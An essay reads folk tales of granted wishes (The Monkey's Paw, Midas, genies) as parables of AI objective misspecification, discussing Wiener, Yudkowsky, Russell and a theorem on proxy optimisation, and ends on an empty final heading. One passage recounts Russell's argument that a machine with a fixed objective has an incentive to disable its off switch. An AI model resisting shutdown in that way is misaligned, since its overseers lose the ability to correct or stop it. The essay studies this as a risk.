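# "The Monkey's Paw," King Midas and genie tales as parables of AI misalignment

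## What happens in these tales, and why do AI writers retell them?

Many countries have old stories about people who get their wish and regret it. King Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold, and then he cannot eat. In W. W. Jacobs's 1902 horror story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for two hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) group such stories together, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener already did in the mid-twentieth century, because they see the same pattern in them. A power much greater than the wisher carries out a request, and the wisher loses something they never mentioned but valued more than what they asked for. These writers worry that a very capable AI system would carry out badly chosen instructions with the same result.

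In AI research, a system's *objective* is what people build, train or tell it to achieve. A *proxy* is a stated or measured objective that covers only part of what people want, just as a count of five-star ratings covers only part of what makes a restaurant good. A *misspecified objective* leaves out or misstates something the person giving it cares about. An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its makers or users want, and a misspecified objective is one cause.

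### The monkey's paw

In Jacobs's story, Mr. and Mrs. White live with their grown son Herbert. Sergeant-Major Morris, an old acquaintance who has spent twenty-one years away soldiering, visits and shows them a dried monkey's paw he brought back from India. Morris says a fakir, a holy man, put a spell on it so that three men could each have three wishes. The fakir wanted to prove, according to Morris, that fate governs human lives and that people who meddle with it come to grief. The paw's first owner used his last wish to ask for death. Morris has had his own three wishes and does not say what they were. He throws the paw on the fire, but White snatches it out. Morris urges him to burn it and, when that fails, tells him at least to wish for something sensible.

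Mr. White cannot think of anything to wish for. "It seems to me I've got all I want," he says. Herbert suggests two hundred pounds, which would clear the debt on the house, so his father holds up the paw and says, "I wish for two hundred pounds." He cries out that the paw twisted in his hand like a snake, but nobody else sees it move. At breakfast Mrs. White asks how two hundred pounds could hurt anyone. Herbert suggests that it might drop on his father's head from the sky, then leaves for work.

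Later that day a nervous man from Maw and Meggins, Herbert's employers, comes to the door and tells the parents that Herbert is dead, "caught in the machinery". The firm admits no liability but offers them two hundred pounds in consideration of his services.

About a week after the funeral, Mrs. White remembers that they have two wishes left. Her husband does not want to use them, because Herbert has been dead ten days and the machinery damaged his body so badly that White knew him only by his clothes. She insists, and he says, "I wish my son alive again." Nothing happens for a while, and they go back to bed. Then there is a knock at the front door. Mrs. White realises that it took so long because the cemetery is two miles away. She runs down and struggles with the bolt while White gropes on the floor for the paw, which he finds just as the bolt comes back. Jacobs never gives the words of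 the third wish, but presumably White asks for whatever is outside to go away or to be dead again. The knocking stops, and Mrs. White opens the door to an empty road.

No character ever sees what was knocking, and Jacobs also leaves open whether the paw is magic at all. White recalls Morris telling him that the wishes came true so naturally "that you might if you so wished attribute it to coincidence". Factory machinery did kill people in 1902, so Herbert's death could have been an ordinary accident. Apart from Morris's word and the twist White felt in his hand, the only sign of magic in the first wish is that the compensation matches the sum he wished for. When Mrs. White argues that a second wish should work because the first one did, her husband stammers that it was "a coincidence".

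### Midas

The mistake in Midas's wish is easier to identify. The best-known ancient version is in book 11 of Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem from about AD 8. Country people in Phrygia, in what is now Turkey, catch old Silenus drunk and bring him to their king, Midas. Midas recognises his friend, feasts him for ten days, and then returns him to his foster-son Bacchus, the god of wine. Delighted, Bacchus lets Midas choose his reward. In Brookes More's 1922 translation, Midas answers: "Cause whatsoever I shall touch to change at once to yellow gold."

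Bacchus grants the wish "with grief that Midas chose for harm and not for good". He does not trick the king, and Ovid records no warning from him.

Midas goes off happily to test his wish, and at first it gives him what he wanted. He turns a twig to gold, then a stone, a clod of earth, some ripe wheat, an apple and the doorposts. Even the water he washes in looks golden as it runs off his hands. Then his servants lay the table. The bread hardens when he picks it up, the meat turns to gold as soon as his teeth touch it, and the wine he has mixed with water becomes liquid gold in his mouth. Midas cared about eating but did not think to mention it, so his wish is a misspecified objective in the AI writers' sense. Ovid is more interested in Midas's character than in the wording of the wish, and remarks that he deserved to be tormented by the gold.

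Ovid's ending is kinder than people tend to remember. Midas admits he has done wrong and begs for pity, and Bacchus cancels the gift because he has confessed. Bacchus sends him to the source of the Pactolus, the river that runs past Sardis, to plunge in his head and body. The power passes into the water, which is how Ovid explains the gold along the river. Midas comes to hate riches and takes to the woods with the god Pan, but he is still foolish. When Apollo beats Pan in a music contest, Midas makes his second bad decision by disputing the verdict, and Apollo gives him the ears of an ass.

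More than three centuries earlier, Aristotle used the fable in an argument about money in *Politics*, book 1, chapter 9. Some people, he says, think wealth is just a quantity of coin. Others reply that coin has value only by agreement, so it would be useless for any necessary purpose if its users changed their minds. A man with plenty of money may also be short of food, and Aristotle finds it absurd to call anyone well off who "may perish with hunger", as Midas might when everything he touched turned to gold. Aristotle doesn't mention a river or a pardon. He adds that trade, which has money as its goal, sets no limit on how much of it a person should acquire.

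This use of the tale comes closer than the other old ones to the idea of a proxy. Money is valuable because people can exchange it for food and other things they need. Midas gets more and more gold, the proxy, but his way of getting it destroys the things it was supposed to represent.

Many people also remember Midas turning his daughter to gold, but she isn't in Ovid's story of the golden touch. She appears in Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Golden Touch*, from his children's book *A Wonder-Book for Girls and Boys* (1852). The narrator introduces her as a little girl "whom nobody but myself ever heard of" and then decides to call her Marygold. His joke strongly supports the usual view that Hawthorne made her up, though it cannot prove that no earlier storyteller had the idea.

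Hawthorne changed the story as well as the cast. His Midas wants gold partly for Marygold's sake, believing that the best thing he can do for her is to leave her the largest pile of coins in history. The stranger who visits his locked treasure-room (Bacchus, though unnamed) asks whether he is sure that the Golden Touch will satisfy him and that he will never regret it. "How could it fail?" says Midas. The next morning his spectacles turn to gold and he can't see through them, but he decides that Marygold will soon be old enough to read to him. His roses turn to gold too, and she cries because they have lost their scent. When his breakfast turns to metal, he is hungry but still thinks one meal is too small a reason to give up the Touch. Then Marygold runs to comfort him, and Midas, who often said that she was worth her weight in gold, kisses her and turns her into a gold statue.

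When the stranger returns, he asks Midas whether he has faithfully kept his promise. Midas does not dispute it, but answers, "Gold is not everything." The stranger sends him to the river with a pitcher, and the water he collects brings Marygold back.

### Genies, and a great many sausages

Mrs. White says that the paw "sounds like the *Arabian Nights*", and AI writers also use genies as examples. They have in mind a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded but defeats its purpose. Such genies are surprisingly hard to find in the famous old tales, where some are dangerous and some are helpful, but neither kind needs to quibble over wording. Genies come from the jinn, spirits of Arabian and Islamic tradition. "Genie" is the form Antoine Galland used in his French translation of the *Nights*, which began to appear in 1704.

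The dangerous sort of genie appears in "The Fisherman and the Jinni", which Hivemind's *The Story of the Fisherman* reprints in Edward William Lane's nineteenth-century translation. On his fourth cast, a poor fisherman nets a brass bottle with King Solomon's seal on the stopper. He opens it, and a gigantic jinni comes out and says it will kill him. Solomon had shut it in the bottle and had it thrown into the sea for rebelling against him. For the first hundred years, the jinni vowed to make its rescuer rich for ever; for the next hundred, to give him the treasures of the earth; and for four hundred more, to grant him three wishes. When nobody came, it withdrew these offers in a rage and swore to kill whoever let it out, leaving him only the choice of how to die. The fisherman saves himself by saying he cannot believe that so large a creature fitted into so small a bottle. The jinni goes back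 in to show him, and he puts the stopper on.

The story of Aladdin was not part of the Arabic *Nights*. Hanna Dyab, a young Syrian traveller, told it to Galland in Paris in 1709, according to Horta's *Tales of Aladdin and Their Tellers from Aleppo to Paris*. Aladdin's two genies, one in a lamp and one in a ring, are servants, and National Geographic describes both as coming to his aid and granting him wishes. There are few limits on what he can have. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, the genie of the ring cannot undo the other's work, and a genie flatly refuses when an enemy tricks Aladdin into asking for the egg of a roc, a giant bird. The request would have cost Aladdin his life if the genie had not known about the trick. The genie therefore considers how Aladdin came to make the wish as well as its wording.

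Folklorists classify the comic tales as type 750A in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, the standard catalogue of folktale plots. Ashliman's *Foolish Wishes* (2002) collects versions from France, Sweden, Estonia, Hungary and England, and Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of ‘The Three Wishes’* (2018) notes others in medieval Persian texts.

The version by the seventeenth-century French author Charles Perrault is typical. Jupiter promises a woodcutter three wishes and advises him not to be hasty. The man agrees with his wife Fanny to sleep on it, but while drinking by the fire he says he wishes they had a black pudding. One comes wriggling out of the hearth. Fanny, who had been thinking of kingdoms and diamonds, scolds him until he loses his temper and wishes the pudding onto the end of her nose, where it sticks. He could use the last wish to become king, but his queen would have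 a yard of pudding on her face, so he uses it to remove the pudding. In the Hungarian version, the sausage hangs from the husband's nose. In the Estonian version, the couple have three days to think and do no better.

The granter in these tales, who may be a fairy or a fine lady returning a borrowed brewing pan, hands over the sausage that somebody asked for without twisting the wish. At most, a wisher could complain that the magic treats a curse shouted in anger as a serious request. The morals concern the wishers. Ashliman's Estonian storyteller concludes that luck not taken at once is lost for good. In the Hungarian tale, the couple stop quarrelling, work hard and in time earn the heifers, horses and pig they had meant to wish for. In Interesting Literature's retelling of the text that Iona and Peter Opie printed in *The Classic Fairy Tales*, the husband decides that from then on they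 should wish for nothing and be happy with what they have.

Two other stories in Ashliman's collection come much closer to the AI writers' pattern. In "The Three Wishes", from the *Nights*, a man learns on a holy night that God will grant him three prayers, and on his wife's advice he prays for a larger penis. It grows as big as a column, and he can neither sit nor stand. His wife protests that she never asked for anything so large. He prays to be rid of it, and it disappears altogether, so he uses the last prayer to return to how he was. The first two prayers each asked for a change without saying how much. The narrator blames the wife and draws no lesson about wording.

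In the *Panchatantra*, an old Indian collection of fables, a weaver spares a tree, and the spirit living in it grants him a wish. His friend the barber tells him to ask for a kingdom. His wife suggests a second head and another pair of arms, so that he can weave two pieces of cloth at once. He takes her advice and gets exactly what he asks for. The extra head and arms would have let him make more cloth, but when he arrives home the townspeople take him for a demon and beat him to death.

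Neither story has a genie granting the wishes, so they don't show when the genie who twists a wish's wording first appeared. That genie is now a stock character. TV Tropes names two kinds, the "Literal Genie", who may only be dim or may want to teach the wisher a lesson, and the "Jackass Genie", who wants to hurt people. The wiki traces the malice to older myths in which sorcerers enslaved the djinn. That might explain a grudge, but it doesn't date the character. Aladdin's genies are also enslaved, and they show no sign of a grudge. Film and television made the genie a comic servant in the 1960s, and in 1997 the horror film *Wishmaster* built its whole plot on a djinn who grants wishes in ways that maim the wisher. It is an open question when the type first became common, but it may well have been after Jacobs wrote "The Monkey's Paw".

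## How does a tale about wishes become an argument about machines?

Norbert Wiener was comparing machines to the monkey's paw by 1949. He taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had recently launched cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The New York Times asked him to describe the coming machine age. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) reports that the Sunday editor disliked his first draft and had him write a second. The newspaper then asked him to resend the first so that it could combine the two, but Wiener was travelling in Mexico and gave up. The second draft sat in his university's archives until a scholar found it in 2012.

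Much of the essay is about factories, and about workers whom nobody will want to hire at any wage. Near the end, Wiener predicts that the machines will do what we ask, even when we should have asked for something else. He says folk tales are a better guide to this danger than sociology books, and he gives "The Monkey's Paw" as a modern example. He also warns that once machines learn from experience, the more independence they gain, the more they may defy us, and he says the genie will not willingly go back in the bottle.

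In the 1954 revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener compares a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, because it is "completely literal-minded". He compares one that can learn to the jinni in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owners would have made. By 1964, he thought that learning machines would be literal-minded too.

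He doesn't explain the change, but a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM probably influenced it. Wiener (1960) reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines of this kind could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. They gave weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, reviewed past games, and adjusted the weights to fit the games they had won. This learning produced tactics their programmers had not foreseen, but it did not change the machines' objective, which was still to win at checkers.

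### A machine told to win

Wiener makes the argument in full in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short 1964 book on cybernetics and religion. He writes that magic in the tales is "singularly literal-minded" and grants what you ask for, which may not be what you should have asked for or what you meant. If you ask for £200 and don't add that your son must survive, you will get £200 whether he lives or dies. Wiener expects the same of automatic machines, including those that learn. A machine set to play for victory will pursue victory as the rules define it and ignore everything else.

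That does no harm in checkers, where winning by the rules is all anyone wants. But Wiener assumed that the United States, the Soviet Union or both were toying with using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could hardly learn from real nuclear wars. Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that humanity would probably be wiped out before there had been enough of them to teach it. The machine would have to learn from a war game, and somebody would have to write down what counted as winning. If they forgot to include the survival of their own side, the machine might find a policy that won the game but exterminated the people it was playing for. Wiener thought this kind of mistake quite likely, because war games had always lagged behind real wars and no general had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons.

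Wiener's argument depends less on the folk tale than it seems to. The tale gives readers a picture of a power that takes wishes literally, but whether a machine is such a power depends on how the machine works. His evidence that machines can be is game-playing programs, which choose moves by a score and ignore whatever the score leaves out. Extending this to all future learning machines was a guess, though a reasonable one in 1964.

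People give each other incomplete instructions every day, mostly without disaster. Wiener attributes this to feedback. We usually get what we want in stages, comparing the results so far with what we expected, and "we can turn back before it is too late". The danger grows when a machine does the checking itself and nobody can inspect it until it has finished. He says he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab if it headed for a tree.

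Wiener's 1960 article has a more ordinary example. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, and a huge stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because his brain no longer receives signals about his body's position. A fast machine can put its operators in the same state, since it may finish the job before they understand what it is doing.

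In the article's best-known sentence, Wiener says that if we use a machine we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The warning is conditional because a flawed purpose is much less dangerous in a machine that people can watch and stop.

Wiener also did not think that engineers could solve the problem with "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. An engineer who knows that a pump may explode can design it to empty itself instead, but a badly chosen objective is dangerous because of something nobody thought of. He argued that vague objectives had done little damage in the past only because people lacked the power to carry them out thoroughly. For work such as translation, where he doubted that anyone could write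 down rules for a good result, he recommended keeping a human expert in the system to criticise the machine's output.

### The Outcome Pump

An obvious fix for the war game is to add survival to the definition of victory. In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argued that such fixes would never be enough. He imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, a small time machine with no mind. It resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so the user only sees a history in which that outcome occurred. If you connect it to a coin and choose heads, the coin will come up heads. You can also score outcomes on a scale, so that a higher score makes a reset less likely.

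Suppose your mother is trapped in a burning building and you use a wheelchair, so you cannot go in after her. You set the pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her into the air. The explosion kills her, but it also moves her away from the centre very fast, so it ranks higher on the scale you chose than a firefighter carrying her to the pavement.

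You might then specify that she must be alive. That rules out the explosion, but she could still come out with terrible burns, or never wake up. If you add that she must be unhurt, a rescuer could die saving her. You could forbid that too, but then you would have to decide how much risk to a rescuer is acceptable, and whether it is worth getting her out if a beam has crushed her foot. Yudkowsky repeats this last question with worse and worse injuries to show how many judgments a person relies on without stating them. Each new condition removes the bad outcomes you have thought of, and the pump then favours the highest-scoring future that remains, which may be bad in a way you didn't foresee.

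Yudkowsky also explains that the first wish sounded safe because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, so we don't think to forbid it. He concludes that a wish would have to contain the whole of human morality to be safe with a device like this. The alternative is a genie that already shares our values, in which case we would hardly need to word the wish at all.

I would be too quick to apply this to every machine, however, and the essay's own device shows why.

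The pump searches every physically possible future, with no preference for ordinary methods. The argument is strong for any system that searches this way. A system that started from the ways people usually rescue each other would rarely arrive at blowing up the gas main. Whether AI systems are more like the pump or the rescuer is a separate question.

### Variables that nobody mentioned

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, says in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. The result may be very bad, he says, if people care about one of those others. He compares this to the old tales of King Midas, the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you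 want."

A system that plans delivery routes might be scored only on speed. The drivers' rest is not in the objective, but every minute cut from it makes deliveries faster, so the system can improve its score by cutting rest until it reaches a legal limit or a driver is exhausted. Russell's "often" is needed because the system gains nothing by changing a variable that doesn't affect speed, such as the colour of the vans.

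By 2016, Russell was calling this "the old King Midas problem," as he did in an interview in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016). In his talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), he used the name for stating an objective that doesn't match what we want. He quoted Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine, but left out the condition that people cannot interfere with the machine.

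The same talk gives a reason why people might not be able to stop the machine. A machine with the fixed objective of fetching coffee will fail if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one has an incentive to disable its off switch. Wiener worried that machines would act too fast for people to stop them in time, and Russell adds that a machine with the wrong objective may prevent people from stopping it at all. Both dangers can arise without malice or consciousness. Russell (2022) says in *If We Succeed* that a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly are enough.

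Russell's solution is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and treat a request as evidence about them. Russell told Conn that such a machine would ask Midas whether he meant to include his food, drink and relatives, and might suggest that he turn things to gold by pointing at them and saying a magic word instead. It would also have a reason to let a person switch it off, since the attempt is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

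### When the loss has no limit

Russell had said only that the result may be very bad. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives mathematical conditions under which it must be. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for shared resources, so they cannot all increase without limit. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of them. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible, without taking the other attributes into account.

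The paper's example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality. The site's true value to them rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same thing happens in the model whichever two of the four attributes they reward.

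The first theorem makes Russell's point precise. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could raise its score by shifting a little more from it to an attribute the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome might not be bad, since people may gain more from the attributes that went up than they lose from the others.

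Their second theorem identifies when it must be bad. For every level of true value, u, the set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u must be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the total value stays above a fixed level. If that holds, and a neglected attribute can fall low enough, then pushing any incomplete proxy to its limit will take true value down to u or below, however low u is. If it doesn't hold, the robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit without true value being certain to fall this way.

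Suppose Midas has 10 units of resources to divide between gold, g, and food, f, so that g + f = 10. The true value of a division to him is ln g + ln f, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of gold or food is therefore worth less than the one before, and running out of either is disastrous. The robot's proxy for this value is g alone.

| Gold (the proxy) | Food | True value |
|---|---|---|
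| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Midas starts with plenty of food and little gold, so the wish makes him better off until he has five units of each. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. By the bottom of the table, the robot is gaining less than a tenth of a unit of gold at each step, and Midas is losing more than he ever gained. Every further tenfold cut in food lowers the true value by about another 2.3.

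The example meets the theorem's conditions if we measure each good by its logarithm, which can be negative, as the theorem allows, even though an amount of food cannot. Let x = ln g and y = ln f. The true value is x + y, and the resource limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 10. Neither x nor y can exceed ln 10, so if their sum is at least u, neither can be less than u − ln 10. The set of feasible points with x + y ≥ u is therefore bounded, and it is also closed, as the theorem requires.

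This example illustrates the proof. Of all the divisions worth at least 0 to Midas, the one with the most gold gives him about 9.90 units. The robot can still get more gold by taking more food, so it goes past that point, and every division beyond it is worth less than 0 to him. The same reasoning works if we replace 0 with −100 or any other number.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If Midas had a locked pantry with 0.1 units of food that the robot could not touch, his losses would stop at −0.01. If gold and food were perfect substitutes for him, so that the true value was g + f, every division would be worth 10 and the robot would do no harm. The theorem is a warning about things that people cannot do without or replace, when they are controlled by a system that never stops optimising.

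Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that two changes to the model can help. The first lets the objective refer to the whole state of the world, so designers can penalise side effects on things they never listed. In the Midas example, however, a robot forbidden to reduce his food would leave him with 2 units of gold and 8 of food, safe but no richer. The second lets the person check the results at regular intervals and replace the proxy. Midas could ask for gold, check when he has five units each of gold and food, and then ask for something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating can benefit the person even under pessimistic assumptions about how the robot behaves. This is close to Wiener's point about feedback, and it depends on the robot still accepting new instructions.

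### From the designer's wish to the user's

Wiener and Russell mostly discuss a *designer's wish*, the objective that a developer sets through programming or training. Wiener writes about the definition of victory "according to which you program the machine", and Russell writes about fixed objectives "that we ourselves have inserted". The tales are an odd fit for this idea because nobody who makes a wish in them has built the thing that grants it.

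Midas is more like a person typing a request into a finished AI system, so his wish is a *user's wish*. Some retellings now use the story this way. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt from Toby Walsh's book *God AI* that Live Science published on December 5, presents the danger as a poorly thought-out prompt to an advanced AI, with potentially disastrous consequences.

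The change affects who made the mistake and who can correct it. A developer who discovers a bad objective can retrain the system, whereas a user can only reword the request or try to stop the system. Training has also shaped the system before it receives a prompt, so the wording may not be to blame for a bad result. Conn imagines someone who has forgotten to buy meat, asks a household robot for a high-protein dinner, and comes home to find that it has cooked the cat. The owner could have told the robot not to do that, but most people would blame whoever built a robot that needed the instruction.

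## Do the tales show what AI writers say they show?

One way to test the AI reading of a tale is to ask whether a better-worded wish would have saved the wisher. If so, the trouble was a misspecified objective, as the AI writers say, and otherwise the tale is about something else.

### Would better wording have helped?

More careful wording would have helped Midas. His words, "whatsoever I shall touch," cover bread and wine as well as twigs and stones. He could have asked for a touch that worked only when he wanted it to. His gift is an example of *literal misreading*, which means granting the words of a request in a sense the wisher did not intend.

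It is hard to say what Midas intended. In Ovid, he spends the time before his meal happily imagining everything made of gold, so at that point he seems to want what he asked for, but he hasn't thought about food. In Hawthorne's version, the stranger's questions are too general to help someone who hasn't noticed the problem, though a question about breakfast might have helped.

The golden touch also differs from the machines that AI writers worry about. In Ovid, Midas turns whatever he touches to gold, but nothing changes unless he touches it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes his value as "maximize gold production", but a maximiser would seek out more things to convert, and Ovid's Midas doesn't. The tale is a good example of a request that covers too much, but a poor example of a system that never stops pursuing it.

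Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which Wiener retells alongside "The Monkey's Paw", comes closer to that. A lazy apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water. He would have been safe if he had told it to stop when the barrel was full, but he didn't, so it keeps fetching. He can't remember the words that stop it, and he is close to drowning when his master comes home.

Mr. White's case is different because he gets the two hundred pounds he wants. This is a case of *harmful means*, in which the wisher gets the result he wanted by a route he would never have accepted. Wiener's remedy, a condition protecting the son, Herbert, might have been enough if the paw merely took wishes literally. But if Morris is right, Jacobs's fakir made the spell to bring meddlers to grief. That would make the paw a *hostile granter*, a power that intends the wisher to suffer, and it could still have harmed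 Mrs. White or Mr. White himself if the wish had protected only Herbert.

The choice of victim also suggests that the power behind the paw is not indifferent. A forgotten legacy would be a more obvious way to get two hundred pounds to Herbert's parents than killing their healthy young son. Herbert had also suggested the sum and said of seeing the money, "I bet I never shall." An indifferent power would have no particular reason to pick him, but Jacobs did, because he was writing a horror story.

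Wording might have mattered more for the second wish. Before he makes it, White is terrified that it will bring back the mutilated body he had to identify. He could have asked for Herbert as he was at breakfast on the day he died. But Jacobs never shows what is at the door, so readers can't tell whether the paw granted the wish as White meant it. Mrs. White might have been content with whatever was there, since she asks her husband whether he thinks she fears the child she nursed.

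The other tales are mixed. The man in the *Nights* who prayed for a larger penis only needed to say how much larger. The weaver in the *Panchatantra* got the extra head and arms he asked for, and his neighbours took him for a demon. He needed a different wish, because rewording this one would not have calmed them. The woodcutter with the black pudding wasn't trying to make a wish. The fisherman's jinni has already sworn to kill him before the fisherman asks for anything, yet Wiener includes that tale when he says that the danger in "all these tales" seems to lie in the literal-mindedness of magic.

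### Indifferent and hostile granters

An indifferent optimiser pursues its objective and gives no weight to anything else. It can take a request too literally or fulfil it by harmful means, but it cannot be a hostile granter, because it does not aim to make anyone suffer.

How much careful wording helps depends on whether the granter is hostile or picks at random. Suppose there are a hundred ways for two hundred pounds to reach the Whites, and ten of them hurt somebody. A granter that picked at random would hurt somebody one time in ten. If White ruled out nine of the harmful ways, the risk would fall to one in 91. A hostile granter would choose a harmful way every time until White had ruled out all ten.

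An indifferent optimiser, however, takes the way of granting a wish that scores best, rather than picking at random. If speed is what counts, it will take the quickest way, which may be harmless even if nobody told it to avoid harm. But if the quickest is the one harmful way that White forgot to rule out, it will take that as reliably as a hostile granter would. The Whites could not tell from a single disaster which kind of power they had.

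*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that involves no malice. An AI asked to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases concludes that the best way is to eliminate all life, which would bring the prevalence to zero. One could call this a literal misreading, since nobody meant that by "reduce", or a case of harmful means, since anyone would refuse that way of ending disease. Which description fits depends on how much of what people want one counts as part of the request. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the two are the same, because Midas's food and Herbert's life would both be attributes that the objective leaves out.

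### What the retellers changed

In Wiener's summary of "The Monkey's Paw," the son leaves for work before his parents hear about the paw, but in Jacobs's story the son, Herbert, is in the room and proposes the wish. Omitting this makes his death look less like a punishment, which suits Wiener's view that the magic is merely literal.

Wiener also adds a third wish, which Jacobs never states. He has White wish "that the ghost should go away", and says the parents know that the visitor is their son "but not in the flesh". The ghost fits his argument poorly, because White asked for his son *alive*, and a power that grants wishes literally should not have sent a ghost. A living but mangled Herbert would have suited the argument better. Wiener's point about the two hundred pounds holds either way.

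In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, Midas starves to death, and in Heylighen's he dies a miserable, lonely death. But he survives in Ovid and in a Latin handbook of myths attributed to Hyginus. In the handbook, as translated on Theoi's *Midas*, a web page of ancient sources, he is "tortured with hunger", begs for release and gets it. The starvation version is closer to Aristotle's, which leaves out the pardon. Theoi also quotes a reference work that reports a different death, in which Midas kills himself by drinking bull's blood.

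The ending in which Midas starves fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem better than Ovid's ending, in which Bacchus lets him undo the wish. Their proof doesn't use the story, so the change affects only the illustration. But readers who know only this version may think the original tale's moral is that such mistakes can't be undone.

Bengio and colleagues present the story as Greek mythology and have Midas turn his daughter to gold, but Hawthorne added the daughter in 1852. Theoi lists only sons for him, and one of them, Anchyrus, dies in a different ancient story. A chasm opens at Celaenae in Phrygia, and an oracle tells Midas that it will close if he throws in his most precious possession. He throws in gold and silver, but it stays open. Anchyrus reasons that nothing is more precious than a human life and rides his horse into the chasm, which then closes. This is arguably a better ancient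 parable about proxies than the golden touch, because Midas treats gold as a measure of what is precious. He misinterprets the oracle's request, and clearer wording would have prevented the mistake.

Midas's daughter makes the story sadder and changes who suffers. In Ovid, only Midas goes hungry because of his wish. The version with the daughter is closer to AI writers' main worry, harm to people who didn't make the wish.

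Bengio and colleagues conclude that Midas's wish needed "subtler and difficult-to-anticipate provisions", and add that a foolproof list of everything unacceptable could be exponentially long. That may be true of instructions to an AI, since thirty independent yes-or-no details of a situation already give 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. It is less true of Midas, because a single provision letting him turn the power off would have covered every food and relative.

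### Taking a wish back

Midas can't turn off the power himself and has to beg Bacchus to do it. Even then, Bacchus only prevents further harm, and Ovid does not say that the golden twig or the apple ever changed back. In Hawthorne's version, however, the river water restores more than five thousand roses as well as Marygold, and the only reminders are some glittering sand and a golden tinge in her hair.

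Heylighen says that in a typical genie story the last wish puts everything back as it was. In Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw," Mr. White's third wish only gets rid of whatever the second one brought to the door, and Herbert is still dead.

The AI argument depends heavily on which of these endings is the right comparison. If people can correct a machine and repair what it has done, they can start with a clumsy request and improve it as they go, which is how Wiener thought people usually get what they want. If they can't, the first request has to be right. An AI system might also still be correctable after it has done something irreparable, as the paw is. The tales contain all these cases and give no reason to expect one more than another from a machine.

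### Wish carefully, or burn the paw

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the Midas story "teaches us to be careful about what we ask for". Morris gives White similar advice when he tells him to wish for something sensible, but only after telling him to burn the paw. White's wish is sensible and still goes wrong, which supports burning the paw. Morris doesn't fully support that conclusion, though. When White asks whether he would take another three wishes if he could, Morris says twice that he doesn't know.

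For AI, wishing carefully would mean specifying objectives better, and burning the paw would mean not building such machines. Bengio and colleagues tell the Midas story, but their recommendation is closer to burning the paw. They want developers to stop building AI agents that pursue goals and instead build what they call a Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals. It could also check what other AI systems do and block any action too likely to break the safety rules under any plausible interpretation of them. Ambiguity in a rule would then be a reason to stop, whereas Midas's ambiguous wish was granted in full.

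Wiener draws a further moral about using great powers for base purposes, which he calls sorcery. His examples are personal profit and nuclear war. Better wording would not answer this objection, because he objects to what the person wants.

### Other people's wishes

Most retellings have one wisher, who gets what he asked for and regrets it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model likewise has one person with one set of preferences. In "The Monkey's Paw," a husband and wife want opposite things. Mr. White calls the second wish "foolish and wicked" but makes it for his wife's sake, then cancels it with the third. She wails with misery at the empty doorstep, and he is relieved enough to run down and join her. No wording could have satisfied them both, and Mr. White got his way because he held the paw.

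Heylighen tells a joke with the same problem. Three friends stranded on an island find a genie who gives them one wish each. The first asks to go to a luxury resort and the second to her old family home. The third feels lonely and wishes the other two were back. All three wishes come true as intended, but the third friend's wish leaves the other two worse off.

A very powerful AI would put most people in the position of those two. Heylighen points out that people disagree even about what counts as harm, and asks whether an AI told to avoid harm should refuse questions about marijuana, junk food or abortion. Somebody would have to decide what counts, and tales about a lone wisher don't show who that should be.

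### What can a story prove?

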